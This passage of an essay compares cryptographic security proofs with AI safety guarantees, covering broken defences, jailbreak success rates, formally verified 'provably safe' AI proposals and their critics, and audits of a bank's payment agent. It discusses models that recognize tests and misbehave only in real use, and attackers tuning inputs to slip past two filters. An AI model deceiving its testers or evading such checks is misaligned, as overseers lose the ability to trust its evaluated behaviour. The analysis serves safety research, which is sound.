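According to the last row, researchers were satisfied with a defence that stopped half of all attacks and gave up on it only when every attack succeeded. Cryptographers are less strict than the first row suggests, since nobody has stopped using AES because of attacks that barely improve on trying every key. Carlini said of machine learning that "We are crypto pre-Shannon", meaning that the field still lacked basic definitions. He thought even a comparison with cryptography in the 1990s was too optimistic.

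Carlini had evidence for this. He and three colleagues had broken all 13 defences they tested from leading conferences between 2018 and 2020. In his 2022 talk he said that AES had become "basically perfect" in less than six years, but that his own field, after more than six years, still published defences that undergraduates could break.

These talks were mostly about image classifiers, but defences for language models had similar problems several years later. In January 2025 Williams-King and colleagues described safety training as an arms race in which developers fix one attack while similar ones remain. They cited a comparison of nine attacks and four defences in which the defences were generally ineffective. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Carlini and others tested twelve recent defences with attacks adapted to each. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of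 the defences, although the designers of most had reported success rates near zero.

Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested. There had been some progress, as its experts needed about 40 times as long to get past the safeguards of one model as those of another released six months earlier. Newer models may resist attacks better.

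Testing cannot establish a failure probability as small as 2^-128, so better defences alone would not give machine learning such a figure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below 10^-4, a tester needs about 30,000 random trials without a failure, and for 2^-128 the tester would need about 10^39 trials. Cryptographers can claim such small probabilities only because they derive them from a hardness assumption.

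### A function that nobody chose

Cryptographers choose a problem because they believe it is hard. They also choose which instances to use, and they can increase the security parameter if attacks improve, as HAWK's designers could have done. AI developers have much less control. Training adjusts a model's weights until it does well on the training examples, and the developers use whatever function results. They don't choose that function for how hard it is to find inputs that make it fail, and nobody has proved how much harder such inputs become to find when the model doubles in size.

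A reduction also needs a place to insert the hard problem. In the proof for Alice's encryption scheme, that place was the ciphertext. The agent's weights come from training, and replacing them with a random instance of factoring would leave an agent that could no longer pay invoices.

The bank can instead rely on a hard problem outside the model. Suppose its payment program accepts a new account only if the finance department has signed the account number with a key kept on a separate machine. If the program is correct and the key stays secret, anyone who makes the agent pay an unapproved account has forged a signature. This holds whatever the invoice says and however the model works, because the program doesn't use the model's output to decide whether an account is approved.

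This guarantee depends on an ordinary hardness assumption, but it covers only what the rule specifies. The agent can still pay the right supplier ten times too much, or accept a false invoice from an approved one. The bank can add limits on amounts, but it cannot write a complete rule for fraud, which is why it wanted an intelligent agent. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a gate for all commands from an AI and claims that even "infinite intelligence" could break its cryptography only by trying every key. This claim assumes that no faster attack exists, but a more intelligent attacker might find one.

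### Proofs about a model of the world

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to extend such rules to everything dangerous an AI could do. They argue that mathematical proof is humanity's most powerful tool for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), because even the most intelligent system cannot prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Checking a proof also takes little computation and does not require trusting whoever wrote it.

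Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, AI systems would discover useful algorithms and write them as ordinary code with a proof that the code meets a specification. Computers, drones and DNA synthesis machines would run only code that has such a proof. People would remain in charge of the specification, with help from AI. The two expect the deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify.

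Tegmark gives a small example in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. A neural network learned to add numbers, and an automated tool turned what it had learned into a Python program. His team then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. He wants governments to require at least quantitative safety bounds for AGI, as they do for drugs, and to ban any AGI without them.

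Tegmark and Omohundro are also among the 17 authors of a broader proposal. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe systems with three components:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

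Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone cannot give enough confidence. They write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This conclusion is weak, since a car with exactly that rate would pass the test 37 per cent of the time. It also holds only if conditions stay the same, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. To illustrate what theory can add, Dalrymple and colleagues say that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better understanding of engineering later reduced the rate to less than 0.4 per cent.

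Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but proved only that it was free of certain internal errors. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed about 20 per cent of the risk to software. By these figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

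Dickson thinks the most serious threats from AI are too complicated to model. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the AI researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the demand for such a proof to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other safety work.

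One reader objected that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than the one his opponents made. Proving that a machine cannot synthesize certain known pathogens does not require simulating a body. Omohundro replied that one can prove limits on a system's behavior without simulating it. He gave the example of a weight on a spring, whose total energy stays constant. If the spring's stiffness is 200 newtons per metre and the energy is 1 joule, the weight can never move more than 10 centimetres from its resting point.

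This proof assumes that nobody pushes the weight. Omohundro acknowledges that an adversary may be able to influence things that engineers treat as fixed or random. For instance, an engineer's calculations for a steel beam are unreliable if someone has tampered with the steel at the factory. Omohundro therefore wants formal models to include ways their own assumptions could fail.

Physicists could also revise their theories. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe AGI is feasible because the next revision might make a proof irrelevant. Omohundro considers this a distant danger. He cites the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that known laws cover everything at energies below 10^11 electronvolts, away from extreme objects such as black holes. Chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts.

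A buyer also has to know that the proof describes her machine. Dickson points out that she would have to inspect its circuits for defects and hidden changes, which a customer who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot do. One sceptic expected proofs about AI hardware to fail because chips round numbers differently and do not always give the same result twice. Omohundro answered that a proof can work with intervals that are certain to contain the true value. But simple interval methods can give limits that are far too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1, they place x - x between -1 and 1, although it is always 0. Omohundro expects AI provers to find tighter limits.

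Omohundro was largely right about AI's ability to prove theorems. In August 2024 he reported that several experts expected AI to match a person with a doctorate at this by 2026. By that year AI systems had proved new results about lattices and written most of the proofs for verified code in Windows' cryptographic library. Dickson, who had never disputed that AI would help with proofs, argued that the hard parts were the model and the specification. The library's developers did still need people to check what their theorems stated.

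The claim that the world model is accurate therefore plays the same role as a hardness assumption in cryptography, since the theorem depends on it and nobody can prove it. Thousands of users rely on the same claim about factoring, so one group of experts can test it for all of them. But each power station or laboratory needs its own world model, which will usually get far less scrutiny.

### Assumptions that somebody could test

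Some people in AI safety doubt that cryptography is a useful example to follow. In one online discussion, a participant warned against seeking airtight guarantees, because people who secure real computer systems try to improve them step by step. Even RSA's security, he wrote, rests on many people having tried and failed to factor large numbers efficiently. Another participant replied that cryptographers had produced extremely valuable innovations by aiming for rigorous guarantees under stated assumptions. The first agreed, but said encryption is only a small part of information security and theory is more limited for deep learning than for cryptography.

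RSA's reliance on an unproven assumption is a weak objection to comparing cryptographic guarantees with guarantees about AI systems. Failed attempts to factor large numbers are evidence for RSA's assumption because everyone agrees on what it means to factor a number. Someone would have to state an assumption about AI models just as clearly before failed attempts to refute it could count as evidence in the same way.

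*A perspective on AI safety*, a personal web page from 2025, suggests starting with the most stable regularities that experiments have found in large models and treating them as explicit assumptions about the average or the worst case. Researchers would derive defences from these assumptions, then try to refute the assumptions directly. When a defence failed, they could tell whether the algorithm or the assumption was at fault.

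The table applies the tests that cryptographers use to several possible assumptions, including those on which the proposals above depend.

| Assumption | Precise? | Independent of the safety claim? | How could someone refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No efficient attacker can make the agent fail | Only if "fail" is | No, it is the safety claim | Show one successful attack |
| A model and its filter are each secure | Only if "secure" is | Partly, since it splits the claim in two | Attack either one |
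| The world model covers everything that can happen | Yes | Yes | Observe something it excludes, possibly in an accident |
| Two safeguards fail independently | Yes | Yes | Measure how often both fail |
| Larger models follow a known scaling law | Yes | Yes | Train a larger model |
| A certain internal signal precedes every harmful act | Yes, for a given detector and a clear definition of harm | Partly | Find one harmful act without the signal |
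| Nothing efficient can tell tests from real use | Yes | Yes | Build a program that can |

An assumption can pass all three tests and still be useless for safety. Scaling laws predict a model's average error at guessing the next word from its size, its training data and the computation used. But you can learn little about rare events from an average. If the error is 10 units larger than usual on one word in a million, the average rises by only 0.00001 from a typical value of about 2. Nobody has a reduction showing that a dangerous failure would violate a scaling law.

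Independence between safeguards is more useful, but an attacker can undermine it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components each fail at most once in n cases, and do so independently, both will fail together at most once in n² cases. Two filters that each miss one fraudulent invoice in 1,000 would then both miss only one in a million. If a tenth of the invoices that get past the first filter also get past the second, the rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times as high. An attacker who can test his invoices on both filters will look for ones that get past both.

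The replacement could be an assumption about signals inside the model. Researchers have found that some concepts correspond to recognizable patterns in the numbers a model computes between input and output. The assumption might be that a detector for such a pattern always gives a reading above some threshold before a fraudulent payment. The reduction would then be simple, because a program that stopped every payment with a reading above the threshold would stop all the fraudulent ones. The assumption would have to hold even for invoices designed to avoid the detector. If the cryptographic assumptions behind undetectable backdoors are true, no efficient detector can work for every possible network, though one might work for the networks that ordinary training produces.

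The assumption about testing, that no efficient program can distinguish tests from real cases, is closest to the form cryptographers use. Dalrymple and colleagues worry about a model that recognizes tests and behaves well only in them, and Williams-King and colleagues compare this to malware that does nothing on an analyst's computer. Suppose the bank's agent makes bad payments in 0.01 per cent of tests but in 2 per cent of real cases. A program could then run the agent on a case and guess "real" whenever the agent makes a bad payment, which would give it an advantage of 1.99 percentage points. If no efficient program has an advantage greater than δ, the failure rate in real use is at most the rate in tests plus δ.

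This reduction works for any model, including one that tries to deceive its testers, as long as a program can recognize a bad payment. But the assumption is false for many existing tests. Joe Needham and colleagues showed in 2025 that leading language models could often tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model would rank them correctly about 83 per cent of the time. More realistic tests would reduce δ, but certifying a failure rate of one in a million would require a δ below one in a million, and measuring a difference that small could take about 10^12 cases.

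The bank can avoid this problem by drawing a secret after the agent has acted. If it audits a random 1 per cent of real payments, the agent cannot behave differently in the audited cases, because nobody has chosen them when it acts. Suppose the agent makes 300,000 payments and one in 1,000 is bad. The chance that all 3,000 audited payments are good is only about 5 per cent. This guarantee needs no hardness assumption if the draw is truly random. But the audit covers only past payments, and an attacker may try something new tomorrow. It also finds failures only after they have happened, which a bank can tolerate with invoices but not with an action whose first failure would be a disaster.
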